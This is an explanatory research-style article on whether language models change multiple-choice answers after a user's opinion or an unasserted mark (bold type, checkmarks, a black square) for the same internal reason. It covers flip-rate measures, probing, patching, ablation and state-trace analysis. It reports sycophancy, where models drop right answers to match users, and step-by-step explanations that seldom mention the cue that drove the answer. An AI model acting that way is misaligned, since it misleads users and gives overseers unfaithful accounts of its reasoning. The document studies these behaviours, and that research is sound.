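# Social deference and perceptual priming as causes of answer shifts in language models

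## Two explanations for why a cue changes an answer

A large language model answers a question by predicting what text comes next, based on everything in the prompt (the text the model receives), including parts that are irrelevant to the question. A model that gets a multiple-choice question right will often switch to a wrong option when something in the prompt points to it, such as a person's stated opinion or even just bold type. Much of the research has focused on opinions and studies *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to give answers that match the user's view. It is less clear whether formatting changes the answer for the same reason.

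Take one question in three versions.

- Plain: "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? (A) argon (B) oxygen (C) nitrogen (D) carbon dioxide"
- With an opinion: the same text, followed by "I think the answer is B."
- With a highlight: the same text, with the second option in bold, as in "(A) argon **(B) oxygen** (C) nitrogen (D) carbon dioxide"

C is right in every version, and neither addition is evidence that air is mostly oxygen. Suppose a model answers C to the plain version and B to the other two. Because it makes the same error both times, we cannot tell from the answers alone whether the errors have one cause or two.

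### Flips and susceptibility

A *cue* is anything in the prompt that points to one answer option without giving valid evidence for it. An *opinion cue* states what a person believes the answer is ("I think the answer is C"). An *ambient cue* is one that nobody asserts, such as a highlight, a checkmark, bold or larger type, or a metadata tag. A cue can point to the right answer, but experimenters mostly aim cues at a wrong option so that a shift shows up as an error.

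A *flip* occurs when the model answers a question correctly without the cue but gives the cued wrong option with it. The *flip rate* is the share of flips among the questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, since only those can flip. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call this the caving rate in *Many Biases, One Circuit*.

*Susceptibility* is the rise in the probability of the cued option, p(B with the cue) − p(B without the cue). It is a finer measure because it includes shifts too small to change the answer. Here is an invented sample of five questions, each with a cue towards a wrong option.

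| Question | Answer without the cue | Answer with the cue | Probability of the cued option, without and with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the atmosphere) | right | cued option | 0.10, 0.60 |
| 2 | right | right | 0.05, 0.25 |
| 3 | right | right | 0.10, 0.10 |
| 4 | right | a different wrong option | 0.15, 0.25 |
| 5 | wrong, but not the cued option | cued option | 0.30, 0.70 |

The model answers four questions correctly without the cue, and only question 1 flips to the cued answer, so the flip rate is 25%. Question 4 also becomes wrong, but the model doesn't choose the cued answer. The rises on the four questions are 0.50, 0.20, 0 and 0.10, so the average susceptibility is 0.20. Question 2 counts toward that average even though its answer didn't change.

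*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) defines the flip rate differently, as the share of all questions on which the model picks the cued option with the cue, minus the share without it. For the sample above, that gives 2/5 − 0/5, or 40%, from the same answers. This method can hide switches in opposite directions, since a model that moves towards the cue on half the questions and away from it on the other half scores zero. For this reason, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) count switches one question at a time in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the denominator.

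How an experimenter reads the answer also matters. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin mostly skip the written reply and take the option letter with the highest probability where the answer begins. In the assistant models they checked, that letter matched the written answer on 94% to 100% of prompts. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), the same three researchers found a mismatch on up to a fifth of prompts.

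### Deference and priming

One explanation for a flip is *social deference*, in which the model changes its answer because a person believes or wants the answer to be B. The other is *perceptual priming*, in which the model changes its answer because B stands out or has come up more often than the other options, regardless of who or what caused this. If the cue is "I think the answer is B", the deference explanation is that "I think" causes the flip, while the priming explanation is that the letter "B" causes it and that bold type would work as well.

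Deference is usually explained by training. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, which is called *pretraining*. They then tune this *base model* into an assistant, partly on human ratings of its answers. Raters can prefer answers that agree with them. Gupta and colleagues explain in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that a reward model (a second model that learns to predict the ratings) can pick up this preference, and that optimising the assistant against the reward model can strengthen the habit of agreeing. Priming can arise from pretraining alone, because ordinary text repeats itself and a good predictor of text will tend to raise the odds of a word that has just appeared.

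Each cue in the running example could work through either deference or priming. The opinion sentence repeats the letter B close to where the answer begins, so it could prime the model without any deference. The highlight could cause deference, because a model could plausibly have learned to treat a highlight as a tacit endorsement. Highlights are usually added by a person, and in worksheets and answer keys they often show which option is right. Both causes could also contribute to the shift towards B on a single question.

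Both terms come from human psychology. In conformity experiments in the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after a group of his confederates had unanimously given a wrong answer. Participants went along with the group on about a third of those trials, though people judging alone almost never made the error. People may conform because they think others know better (informational influence) or because disagreeing is uncomfortable (normative influence). Perceptual priming comes from the study of memory. Someone who has recently read the word "oxygen" will recognise it more easily when it flashes on a screen, even if they don't remember reading it. Psychologists class this as *implicit memory* because it does not depend on conscious recollection, and people with severe amnesia show it as well.

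Both explanations fit language models only loosely. Informational influence carries over reasonably well, since a user's opinion is sometimes evidence of the right answer. Normative influence does not, because a model has no social group to fit in with. The nearest counterpart is training in which agreement earned higher ratings. Priming fits even less well. In humans the effect outlasts the stimulus, whereas the cue is still in the prompt while the model answers. A text model also can't see formatting, and receives bold type as asterisks or tags around the words "(B) oxygen". Picking an option because it stands out is arguably closer to what psychologists study as salience or attention. When applied to models, "priming" has come to cover both prominence and repetition, and the term should not be taken to mean that the process resembles human memory.

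### The standard cue types

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests nine ways of biasing a model's reasoning. Several of the 2026 studies of this problem use cues from that benchmark, and six of the nine methods recur in later work. The table illustrates these six with the atmosphere question. Its last column shows how many percentage points more often GPT-3.5-Turbo (an OpenAI model from 2023) chose the cued wrong option than it did without a cue. "Few-shot" refers to worked examples placed before the real question.

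| Cue type | What the prompt contains | Who stands behind B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user thinks that the answer is B | The user | 23 |
| Planted earlier answer | An earlier reply, in the model's own place in the conversation, that gives B | Apparently the model itself | 33 |
| Distractor argument | A piece of reasoning that ends in B, which the user read somewhere and does not vouch for | An unnamed third party | 67 |
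| Wrong few-shot example | The same question among the worked examples, with B as its label | Whoever labelled the examples | 36 |
| Distractor fact | A note that option B begins with "o", the fifteenth letter of the alphabet | Nobody | 14 |
| Black square | A ■ after the right option in each worked example, and after B in the real question | Nobody | 52 |

The other three cues are a follow-up "Are you sure?", a preference for whichever of two texts comes first, and a betting task. In all the betting task's worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the real question the outcome goes against the odds. Later studies often drop these three cues because they need a different scoring method or exist for only one dataset.

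The sizes in the table do not line up with how social the cue is. The square, which nobody asserts, moved GPT-3.5 more than twice as far as the user's opinion did. Newer open models show something similar. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report how many questions each model flipped on and how many it held firm on. From their counts, the square flipped 65% of these questions in the assistant version of Gemma-2-9B and the suggested answer 14%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures are 60% and 34%, and for OLMo-2-7B they are close, at 49% and 43%. (The counts leave out questions on which the model moved to some third option.)

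This doesn't show that priming is the better explanation, because the prompts differ in too many ways at once. The distractor argument comes with a request not to let it bias the answer, and the wrong example comes with an instruction to ignore incorrect labels. The square comes after examples that link it to correct answers. In the sample prompt that Chua and colleagues print, four worked examples, the first asking for 55 × 123, each have a ■ after the right answer. A ■ then appears beside a wrong option in a question about national income. The model may change its answer because it has picked up the pattern that the square marks the right answer, which may have little to do with the square catching attention. Chua and colleagues suggest that picking up a false pattern from examples may work differently from responding to text that claims an answer is correct.

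The black square is still the nearest thing in the text benchmarks to a checkmark. It sits beside an option, says nothing, and has no speaker. What separates it from a checkmark on a lone question is the source of its meaning, which for the checkmark can only be pretraining. (Models that also read images do shift towards an option with a mark on it in the picture, but there the mark comes in through a different kind of input.)

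An appendix to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations* misleadingly describes the worked examples for this cue as ending in the word "squares". The benchmark's printed prompt has the ■ symbol rather than the word, and Imran and colleagues also describe it as a symbol. Since Gupta and colleagues took their prompts from the benchmark, their results for this cue very probably concern the symbol.

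### Looking inside the model

Asking the model why it chose B does not help much. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 step-by-step explanations from cases where a model gave the cued answer. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the suggested-answer cases and never mentioned the black square. Researchers have therefore started studying the model's internal computation.

Most language models are *transformers*, which split the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to this vector. The last token of the atmosphere question, just before the reply, is the *answer position*. The final state of the vector at that position determines the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

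Each layer has many *attention heads*, small units that copy information from some positions in the prompt to another. When the prompt contains "I think the answer is B", a head might put most of its attention weight on that "B" and add information about the letter to the residual stream at the answer position.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property off the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Gupta and colleagues built theirs from two groups of cued prompts: those on which the model flipped and those on which it resisted, meaning that it gave the right answer with and without the cue. They averaged the activations at the answer position within each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one:

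d = (mean of flipped − mean of resisted) / ‖mean of flipped − mean of resisted‖

The vector d is a direction in activation space. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activations with d, and a high score predicts a flip. If the probe works on the atmosphere question, the model's activations at that point contain information that separates flips from non-flips, but the model may not use it.

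*Activation patching* tests whether a head's output affects the answer. The experimenter runs the plain question and saves the head's output at the answer position, then runs the version with "I think the answer is B" and replaces the head's new output with the saved one. If the answer goes back from B to C, the head carried at least part of the cue's effect. Gupta and colleagues report recovery, the share of flips that a patch reverses over many questions. A patch that restores the right answer on 15 of 20 flips has a recovery of 75%.

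*Ablation* is a cruder method that removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average over many prompts, to see what depends on it. If the model then stops switching to oxygen, the component may have mattered for responding to the cue or for answering questions at all. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, ablating the most influential head of OLMo-2-7B lowered the flip rate from 58% to 48%, but accuracy on the same questions without any cue also fell from 100% to 83%.

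*Steering* means adding a direction to the residual stream, or subtracting it, while the model runs. The direction d from the probe can be used for this. If d affects the choice, subtracting a multiple of it from the activations on the "I think the answer is B" prompt should move the answer back towards nitrogen, and adding it should move the answer further towards oxygen. A random direction of the same length can serve as a control, since any large enough disturbance will change some answers.

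### What depends on the answer

To prevent flattery, a developer might train a model to keep its answers when users state wrong opinions. If opinions and ambient cues act through the same mechanism, the training might also make the model less sensitive to formatting. If they do not, the model could resist users' opinions but still change its answer because of a stray checkmark. This would be a problem in automated grading, for example, where the student's choice is often already marked on the page. The sycophancy tests would not detect the problem, because they contain opinions and no checkmarks.

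Removing a cue's influence can also make answers worse. A user who states an opinion sometimes knows something, while bold type left over from a web page rarely carries any information about the answer. A developer would therefore like to remove the influence of the formatting but keep some of the influence of the user's opinion, which is possible only if the two effects depend on at least partly separate mechanisms inside the model. If they shared one mechanism, a single fix would take less work, but it would also weaken the influence the developer wants to keep.

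Gupta and colleagues used consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a cue, on suggested answers. The training reduced the effect of suggested answers much more than the effect of other types of cue. With one common version of the method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed suggested answers less often, but its average flip rate on five other cue types, including the black square, barely changed.

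## What evidence could tell one cause from two

The training result from Gupta and colleagues seems to favour two mechanisms, but it could also arise if the training changed only the part of the model that detects opinions and both kinds of cue still share all the later processing. Much of the evidence on this question likewise fits more than one internal arrangement, so we need to know what each arrangement predicts.

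### Three possible arrangements

In the simplest case, the same components process both "I think the answer is B" and a checkmark beside B from start to finish. Alternatively, one group of heads could respond to the opinion and another to the checkmark, each raising the probability of B independently. In an intermediate case, different heads might detect the opinion and the checkmark but feed the same later components, which move the answer to whichever option the prompt pointed to.

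| Evidence | One mechanism throughout | Separate mechanisms throughout | Separate inputs, shared answer stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on opinion flips | Also predicts checkmark flips, wherever it works at all | Predicts checkmark flips no better than chance | Predicts checkmark flips in late layers only |
| Patching | The same heads restore the right answer for both cues | Different heads for each cue | Different early heads, the same late heads |
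| Ablation | Removing heads that matter for one cue cuts both kinds of flip | Cuts only that cue's flips | Early heads affect one cue, late heads both |
| Steering with a direction taken from opinion prompts | Changes checkmark flips too | Leaves checkmark flips alone | Changes checkmark flips in late layers only |
| Training against opinions | Protects against checkmarks too | Gives no protection against checkmarks | Protects only if the training alters the shared stage |

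A real model could fail to match any one column exactly, because the two kinds of flip could share some heads but not others. Some sharing is inevitable, since every answer passes through the same final layers. A late component that affects both kinds of flip may just be part of how the model produces any letter. A shared stage is only interesting if it deals with cues in particular. An experimenter can check this by removing the stage and seeing whether the model still correctly answers questions that contain no cue.

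Counting mechanisms doesn't tell us what they do, since a single mechanism could be either priming or deference.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists try to infer the parts of the mind from the effects of brain damage. In a *single dissociation*, damage to one area impairs one ability and spares another. A *double dissociation* adds the reverse case. In a standard example from *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022), lesions of the hippocampus impair memory for events but not procedural memory (learned skills and habits), and lesions of the striatum do the opposite. The reverse case matters because the first result alone could arise if memory for events were simply more fragile, so that mild damage anywhere affected it first.

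Ablation lets researchers run the same kind of test on a language model. In *Translation Heads* (2026), removing one small set of heads made a model's French translations drift into English and other languages. Removing another set caused a different failure, which the paper links to the meaning of the text.

Suppose an opinion flips 40% of the answers a model would otherwise get right, and a checkmark flips 20%. An experimenter removes some attention heads, and opinion flips fall to 10% while checkmark flips stay at 20%. The removed heads can be called the opinion heads.

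The result shows that most opinion flips depend on the opinion heads and that checkmark flips can happen without them. This is evidence against a single mechanism in which both cues rely on the same heads to the same degree. The two cues could still share part of a mechanism, because the opinion heads might only detect opinions and pass that information to a shared answer stage.

The opinion might also work in two ways, through the words "I think" and through the prominence of B, while the checkmark works only through prominence. Removing the opinion heads would then remove the deference and leave the priming, which could account for both the remaining 10% and the checkmark's 20%. In addition, with 100 questions, an observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%, so the true rate could have dropped even if the observed rate did not change.

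Now suppose the experimenter finds other heads, the checkmark heads, whose removal cuts checkmark flips from 20% to 5% but leaves opinion flips at 40%. A more fragile opinion effect can no longer explain the pattern. It also becomes hard to argue that the opinion uses the checkmark's route plus an extra one, since blocking that route should have prevented some opinion flips too.

### Why the scale matters

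Comparing flip rates as percentages can suggest a dissociation where there is none. A flip rate can't go below zero, so a weak cue's rate can fall by fewer percentage points than a strong cue's. Statisticians often use *log-odds* instead, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 10% has log-odds of about −2.2.

Suppose a model gives the cued answer with probability 50% after an opinion and 10% after a checkmark, and removing some attention heads lowers the log-odds of that answer by 2 in both cases. The probabilities fall to about 12% and 1.5%. This is a drop of 38 percentage points for the opinion and less than 9 for the checkmark, so the heads seem to affect mainly the response to opinions, even though their effect on the log-odds is the same for both cues. Real cues differ enough in strength for this to matter, as the black square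 and the suggested answer did in Gemma-2-9B.

The worked example passes this check. Going from 40% to 10% divides the odds by six. The same division would have taken the checkmark from 20% to 4%, but it stayed at 20%.

Log-odds may not be the right scale either. A flip rate counts how many answers change, so it depends on how many were already close to changing before the intervention. In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) call a difference between two effects *removable* if rescaling the scores without changing their order could make it disappear. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus raised this objection in 1978, and Stephens and her co-authors argue that researchers still tacitly assume a linear relation between the process they care about and the score they measure.

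### State-trace analysis

Donald Bamber's *state-trace analysis*, from 1979, avoids having to choose a scale. Suppose that both flip rates depend on one hidden quantity θ, such as the strength of a general tendency to follow cues. Each intervention changes θ, and

opinion flip rate = g₁(θ), checkmark flip rate = g₂(θ).

If neither g₁ nor g₂ ever falls as θ rises, plotting one flip rate against the other must give a *monotonic* curve, one that never turns down, even if we don't know the exact functions. Here are the results of the worked example, with one more removal added.

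| Heads removed | Opinion flips | Checkmark flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| Opinion heads | 10% | 20% |
| Checkmark heads | 40% | 5% |
| Some late heads | 15% | 8% |

The results from the intact model and the model without its opinion heads are compatible with one hidden quantity. Checkmark flips are equally common in both models, as they would be if they had reached a plateau over this range of the quantity. The single dissociation therefore doesn't establish a second quantity.

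When the checkmark heads are removed instead of the opinion heads, opinion flips rise from 10% to 40% and checkmark flips fall from 20% to 5%. If one rate is plotted against the other, no rising curve passes through both points. Ashby and Bamber prove that a monotonic model of this kind fits a set of results if and only if they contain no double dissociation like this one.

A single cause could still explain the first three points in the table, because a falling curve can pass through them. That cause would have to promote opinion flips and suppress checkmark flips, which is hard to imagine in a language model. The late heads rule it out, because removing them lowers both rates. When two measures move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others, the pattern is called a *reversed association*. Kadlec and van Rooij, drawing on a framework that John Dunn and Kim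 Kirsner published in 1988, regard it as sufficient to infer at least two processes.

Ashby and Bamber are more cautious about what we can infer from such a plot, because they also allow for a single quantity that helps up to a point and then hurts, which would trace a bent curve. Four points are too few to rule out a bend, so an experimenter would need many more conditions to see whether the points fill an area or follow a curve.

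Their main objection is that the method counts the quantities that vary but doesn't show how many systems there are. They give the example of a cannonball, whose flight depends on its horizontal and vertical speed but can sensibly be described as either one process or two. In a language model, two varying quantities could belong to two separate mechanisms or to two inputs of a shared answer stage. The experimenter has to look at the late heads directly to tell which.

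A monotonic state-trace plot doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism. Stephens and her co-authors applied state-trace analysis to data from nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning. Many of the dissociations that researchers had taken as evidence for two processes fitted a single curve. Ashby and Bamber reply that the 28 category-learning papers had predicted single dissociations, which a monotonic curve can neither confirm nor exclude.

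Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation by damaging an artificial neural network that had no separate modules for the two abilities. The same could happen in language models, which are also neural networks with densely connected components. A double dissociation between cues would still be much better evidence than a single dissociation, but it would need support from experiments that trace how the two sets of heads connect.

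### Differences between the cues themselves

Even if completely separate sets of attention heads respond to opinions and to checkmarks, the social nature of opinions may not be the reason. The two cues usually differ in several other ways, any of which could explain the result.

The most obvious confound is a difference in strength. If a user's stated opinion shifts answers much more than a checkmark does, it may engage attention heads that an equally strong checkmark would also engage. An experimenter can weaken the opinion ("I have a slight feeling it's B") or strengthen the mark until the two flip rates match.

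The opinion usually comes after the options, close to where the answer begins, whereas the checkmark is inside the list. An attention head that attends more to recent text would respond more to the opinion for that reason alone, so some versions of the prompt should put the opinion before the question.

The opinion also names the letter B, and the checkmark doesn't, so a head that copies repeated letters would respond to the opinion but not to the checkmark. An experimenter could mistake it for a deference head. To help tell the two apart, the experimenter can add a cue with a speaker but no letter ("I think it's the second one") and a cue with a letter but no speaker (a metadata tag reading "key: B").

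Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, control for several of these differences in a study of claims about what other people answered. For each question, all their misleading cues point to the same wrong option and appear immediately before the final instruction. They spread the cued letters as evenly as possible. They also test a filler sentence of similar length, "This question was selected from an evaluation set." As they acknowledge, the filler doesn't rule out priming or recency effects, because it names no option. A better control for priming would mention the cued option without recommending it, as in "Option B is on the second line."

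### Marks as evidence

Cues can also differ in how informative they seem, so a third explanation is that the model treats a cue as evidence. For example, it may take a checkmark as a sign that someone who knew the answer put it there. This isn't deference, because the model is using the mark to estimate what is true, as it would use a reading from an instrument. It isn't priming either, because the effect depends on what the mark means, not on how much it stands out.

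Experimenters know that their checkmark is not evidence of the correct answer, but the model lacks this information. In ordinary text, such marks often do indicate the correct answer. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of shortcuts in medical exam questions, includes typography as one such shortcut, with cases where only the correct option has a visual mark.

Bayes' rule shows how such a mark could reasonably change an answer. Suppose that a lone checkmark appears beside the right option 80% of the time and otherwise beside one of the three wrong options, about 6.7% of the time for each. A model starts with 80% for nitrogen, 10% for oxygen and 5% for each of the other gases. After a checkmark beside oxygen, the probability for oxygen should be

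(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.067) ≈ 57%.

The model should therefore switch to oxygen, even though that answer is wrong. If it had started with 95% for nitrogen and 2% for oxygen, it should have kept nitrogen.

The same reasoning applies to opinions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model that follows a user's false claim is largely using information in the prompt and giving a weak source too much weight. They judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. If they are correct, models could use the same mechanism to weigh opinions and checkmarks as evidence, so finding a shared mechanism would not show that both effects are deference or that both are priming.

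An experimenter can separate the evidential explanation from priming by changing what the checkmark indicates without changing how it looks. If the prompt states that a random number generator placed the checkmark, the mark should no longer affect the answer under the evidential explanation, but it should still do so under priming. If the prompt states that checkmarks show *wrong* options, the evidential explanation predicts a shift away from the marked option, B. These tests are imperfect because a model might miss the statement or treat it as false.

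Testing for deference requires a different prompt, such as "I have no idea, but I'd love it to be B," which expresses a wish but gives no evidence. A neutral sentence that also names B would show how much of the shift comes from the letter alone.

Ravikiran and Vohra varied a source's stated reliability from 20% to 90%. Gemma-4-31B followed the source far more often at 90%, while Qwen3-32B followed it about equally often throughout. The evidential explanation may therefore fit some models better than others. *BASIL* (2025) suggests also measuring how far a model's probability moves and, separately, whether the move takes it closer to what Bayes' rule would give.

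### What probes can get wrong

A probe could probably distinguish opinion prompts from checkmark prompts almost perfectly, but this would be little evidence about whether the answer shifts have one cause or two, because the prompts contain different words and the activations carry traces of those words. The model might represent "a user gave an opinion" and "there is a checkmark" separately, while a single later mechanism responds to both in the same way.

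Probes can also succeed by learning quirks of the training examples. The standard safeguard is a *control task*, in which the experimenter trains the same kind of probe on random labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A probe that scores 85% on real labels and 80% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its success may come from its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Without such a check, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) would have wrongly concluded that information about the colours of objects was readable in all six models it tested.

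Random labels don't control for differences in wording. When a probe compares two sets of items, *Excess Separability* (2026) also requires a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the sets. Such a classifier could tell opinions from checkmarks nearly every time by looking for the word "think".

If a probe trained on opinion flips also predicts checkmark flips, the two may still have different causes. The probe may be detecting how unsure the model was about the question, since any cue will flip an uncertain answer more easily. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a probe for grammatical category might instead be detecting individual words. Comparing questions where the model's answer flipped with questions where it didn't, matched for the model's confidence without the cue, would remove much of this problem.

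*Amnesic probing* tests whether the model uses what a probe reads, by deleting the information and watching the behaviour. If d is again the probe's direction and h is the activation vector, the experimenter replaces h with

h − (h · d)d.

If the direction d is computed from opinion flips and deleting it also reduces checkmark flips, the two cues probably share something the model uses. If checkmark flips don't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Steering results are also hard to interpret. As Barez and colleagues point out, pushing activations along a direction can affect several features at once, so a successful push shows that the direction influences the answer, but not how.

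### What ablation can get wrong

Many attention heads have more than one function, and the OLMo-2 head in *Many Biases, One Circuit* appears to be one of them. A head whose removal reduces both kinds of flip may belong to a shared cue mechanism, or it may help the model read the options or produce an answer letter. Experimenters therefore need to report accuracy on questions without cues and compare the result with that of removing randomly chosen heads.

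Other components can also make up for a removed one. *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current text and help the model repeat what followed it, so they are a plausible cause of priming by repetition. But *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads had little effect in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, because other heads compensated. An experimenter who removed only those five could wrongly conclude that repetition doesn't affect the model's answer.

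Backup heads are hard to find by removing one head at a time. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), eight known backups in GPT-2-small ranked near the bottom for importance while the three main heads were intact. Once the main heads were removed, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, up from 60%. If checkmark flips have such backups and opinion flips don't, removing heads that serve both cues would reduce only the opinion flips, which would look like a single dissociation.

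Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied true-or-false judgements in four models. Of 81 small units downstream of the main ones, 68 responded roughly in proportion to how much of the main signal the researchers removed. Most of these 68 had been working against that signal in the intact model, so the apparent compensation was often a weakening of their opposition rather than a backup switching on.

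Removing a component can be a larger intervention in some prompts than in others, which complicates comparisons between cues. Setting a head's output to zero changes it a lot if the output was large and little if it was already close to zero. The same ablation could therefore disturb opinion prompts much more than checkmark prompts, and that difference alone could produce a dissociation. Ahmad and colleagues instead vary the strength of the intervention in steps, measured against the difference between two contrasting prompts. Doing this for opinions and checkmarks would make the comparison fairer, and each step would add a point to the state-trace plot.

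## The case for one shared mechanism

The simplest possible shared mechanism is repetition. "I think the answer is B" repeats the letter B, and language models tend to produce words that are already in the prompt. A more complex possibility is that a small group of attention heads carries the cued option to the answer, whatever the type of cue. Both ideas have experimental support, but none of the experiments that located the heads used visual marks such as checkmarks or highlights.

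### Repeated words become more likely

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put short texts before simple factual prompts and measured how the probability of each possible next word changed. When "Japan is in Asia" came before "Greece is located on the continent of", the word "Asia" became more likely, even though the sentence about Japan has no bearing on Greece. They call this effect *contextual entrainment*.

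A model becomes more likely to answer with a word from its prompt even when that word is random, such as "Promotion" placed before a question about the colour of mangoes. Averaged over 15 kinds of fact, the probability that the base model Llama-3.1-8B would answer with the random word rose about tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.35%. The assistant version and three other models showed the same effect. Nobody in these prompts believes or wants the answer "Promotion", and a stray word is no evidence about mangoes, so this is priming without deference.

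Induction heads can't fully explain entrainment, because they need an earlier piece of text to recur and entrainment doesn't. Meaning also matters. When placed before the question about Greece, the false sentence "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than the true sentence raised the probability of "Asia". A mechanism that depended only on which words had appeared would treat the two sentences alike.

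### Entrainment heads

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached an on/off switch to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the switches, leaving the model's own weights unchanged, to minimise

logit(distracting word) − logit(correct word) + λ × (share of heads switched off).

A *logit* is the raw score that a model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The first two terms favour settings in which the distracting word scores lower than the correct one, and the last term keeps the number of disabled heads small. Training all the switches together can reveal heads that matter only in combination, which testing heads one at a time would miss.

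For questions about capital cities, the method selected 36 heads. Without an added sentence, the distracting city ranked about 1,757th on average among possible next words. Adding a sentence that mentioned the city raised its average rank to 38th, and switching off the 36 heads lowered it back to 1,290th. Switching them off reduced accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most about three percentage points, so the model does not need these heads to use a prompt in general.

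Entrainment made the wrong city much more likely, but the correct capital still ranked first in all these conditions, so this experiment doesn't show that repetition alone can change an answer.

The method also selected different numbers of heads for different kinds of fact, from 30 to 110. When the researchers repeated the search five times for capital cities, it returned 60 to 96 heads, and any two searches shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had found. Many different sets of heads may therefore perform the same function, and a new search for checkmarks could return a different set even if the mechanism were the same.

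Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that serve all kinds of fact. They also measured whole sentences instead of single words. If c is a sentence in the prompt and q is the question after it, their measure is the average over the words of c of

ln p(word | c, q, earlier words) − ln p(word | q, earlier words).

The measure is positive if a model is more likely to repeat a sentence after reading it, and it was positive across 26 models. In six of them, Liu and Chu trained a set of switches to turn off attention heads for each of 16 kinds of fact, then selected the heads that at least half of the sets had switched off. These shared heads made up only 2% to 4% of the total. Disabling them cut the average measure from 2.02 to 1.11, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. With the shared heads disabled,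 reading the sentence made each of its words about three times as likely, down from about 7.5 times.

Adding an irrelevant true sentence before the question, such as one about Paris before a question about Tokyo, lowered the six models' average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Disabling the shared heads raised it to only 64.5%. These heads account for almost half of the repetition effect but less than a quarter of the lost accuracy, so something else must cause much of the loss.

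Liu and Chu also used first-person opinions on social and political questions. An opinion in the prompt made the models more likely to produce both statements that agreed with it and statements that opposed it. Deference would make only the agreeing statements more likely, so this looks more like priming by topic. Entrainment weakened slowly as model size increased. In the Qwen3 family, the measure for opinions fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in one about fifty times larger.

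### Is an opinion just a repeated letter?

If repeating the letter B multiplied the odds of that answer by ten, a model that gave option B, oxygen, a 10% chance would raise it to 53% after "I think the answer is B", without any deference. But even without that sentence, the prompt contains all four letters as option labels, and benchmark prompts usually list them again in the instructions. The entrainment studies compared words that were in the prompt with words that weren't, so they did not measure the effect of an extra mention, which may be much smaller than the effect of the first.

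Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested repetition more directly in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. In their prompts, a user argues for a wrong answer before listing the options. They also wrote a second version of each argument that replaced the answer's name with a description, such as "the Father of History" for "Herodotus". The table shows the flip rates.

| Model | Argument names the answer | Argument describes the answer |
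|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 30% | 17% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 55% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 21% |

Replacing the name with a description eliminated 28% to 60% of the flips. Repeating the name could explain at most about that share, and probably less, because a description is also harder to understand. The remaining flips can't come from copying a name. They could still come from looser priming, in which a description of Herodotus makes his name more likely, but the model would still have to connect the description to the right option.

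### Readers and writers

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues looked for heads that do this kind of work for several cues. They used the suggested answer, the planted earlier answer, the distractor fact and the wrong few-shot example. They describe two kinds of head, both defined by what happens at the answer position:

- A *reader* is a head whose strongest attention falls on the letter of the cued option more often than on any other token.
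- A *writer* is a head that reverses many flips when patched, although its strongest attention usually falls somewhere else.

In the atmosphere example, a reader would pick up the B from the user's opinion, and a writer in a later layer would use it to make B the answer.

The researchers patched heads in the middle layers one at a time and ranked them by how many flips each patch reversed. They then patched the top eight together on other flips, though in Llama a fifth of the test flips had also been used for the ranking. Across all four cue types combined, this reversed 92% of the flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

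The eight heads found by pooling the four cue types could belong to four separate mechanisms, with two heads for each cue. To check this, the researchers ranked the heads again using only three cue types and tested them on the fourth.

| Cue type left out of the ranking | Flips of that type reversed, Llama-3.1-8B | Flips of that type reversed, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
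| Planted earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| Distractor fact | 81% | 69% |
| Wrong few-shot example | 93% | 69% |

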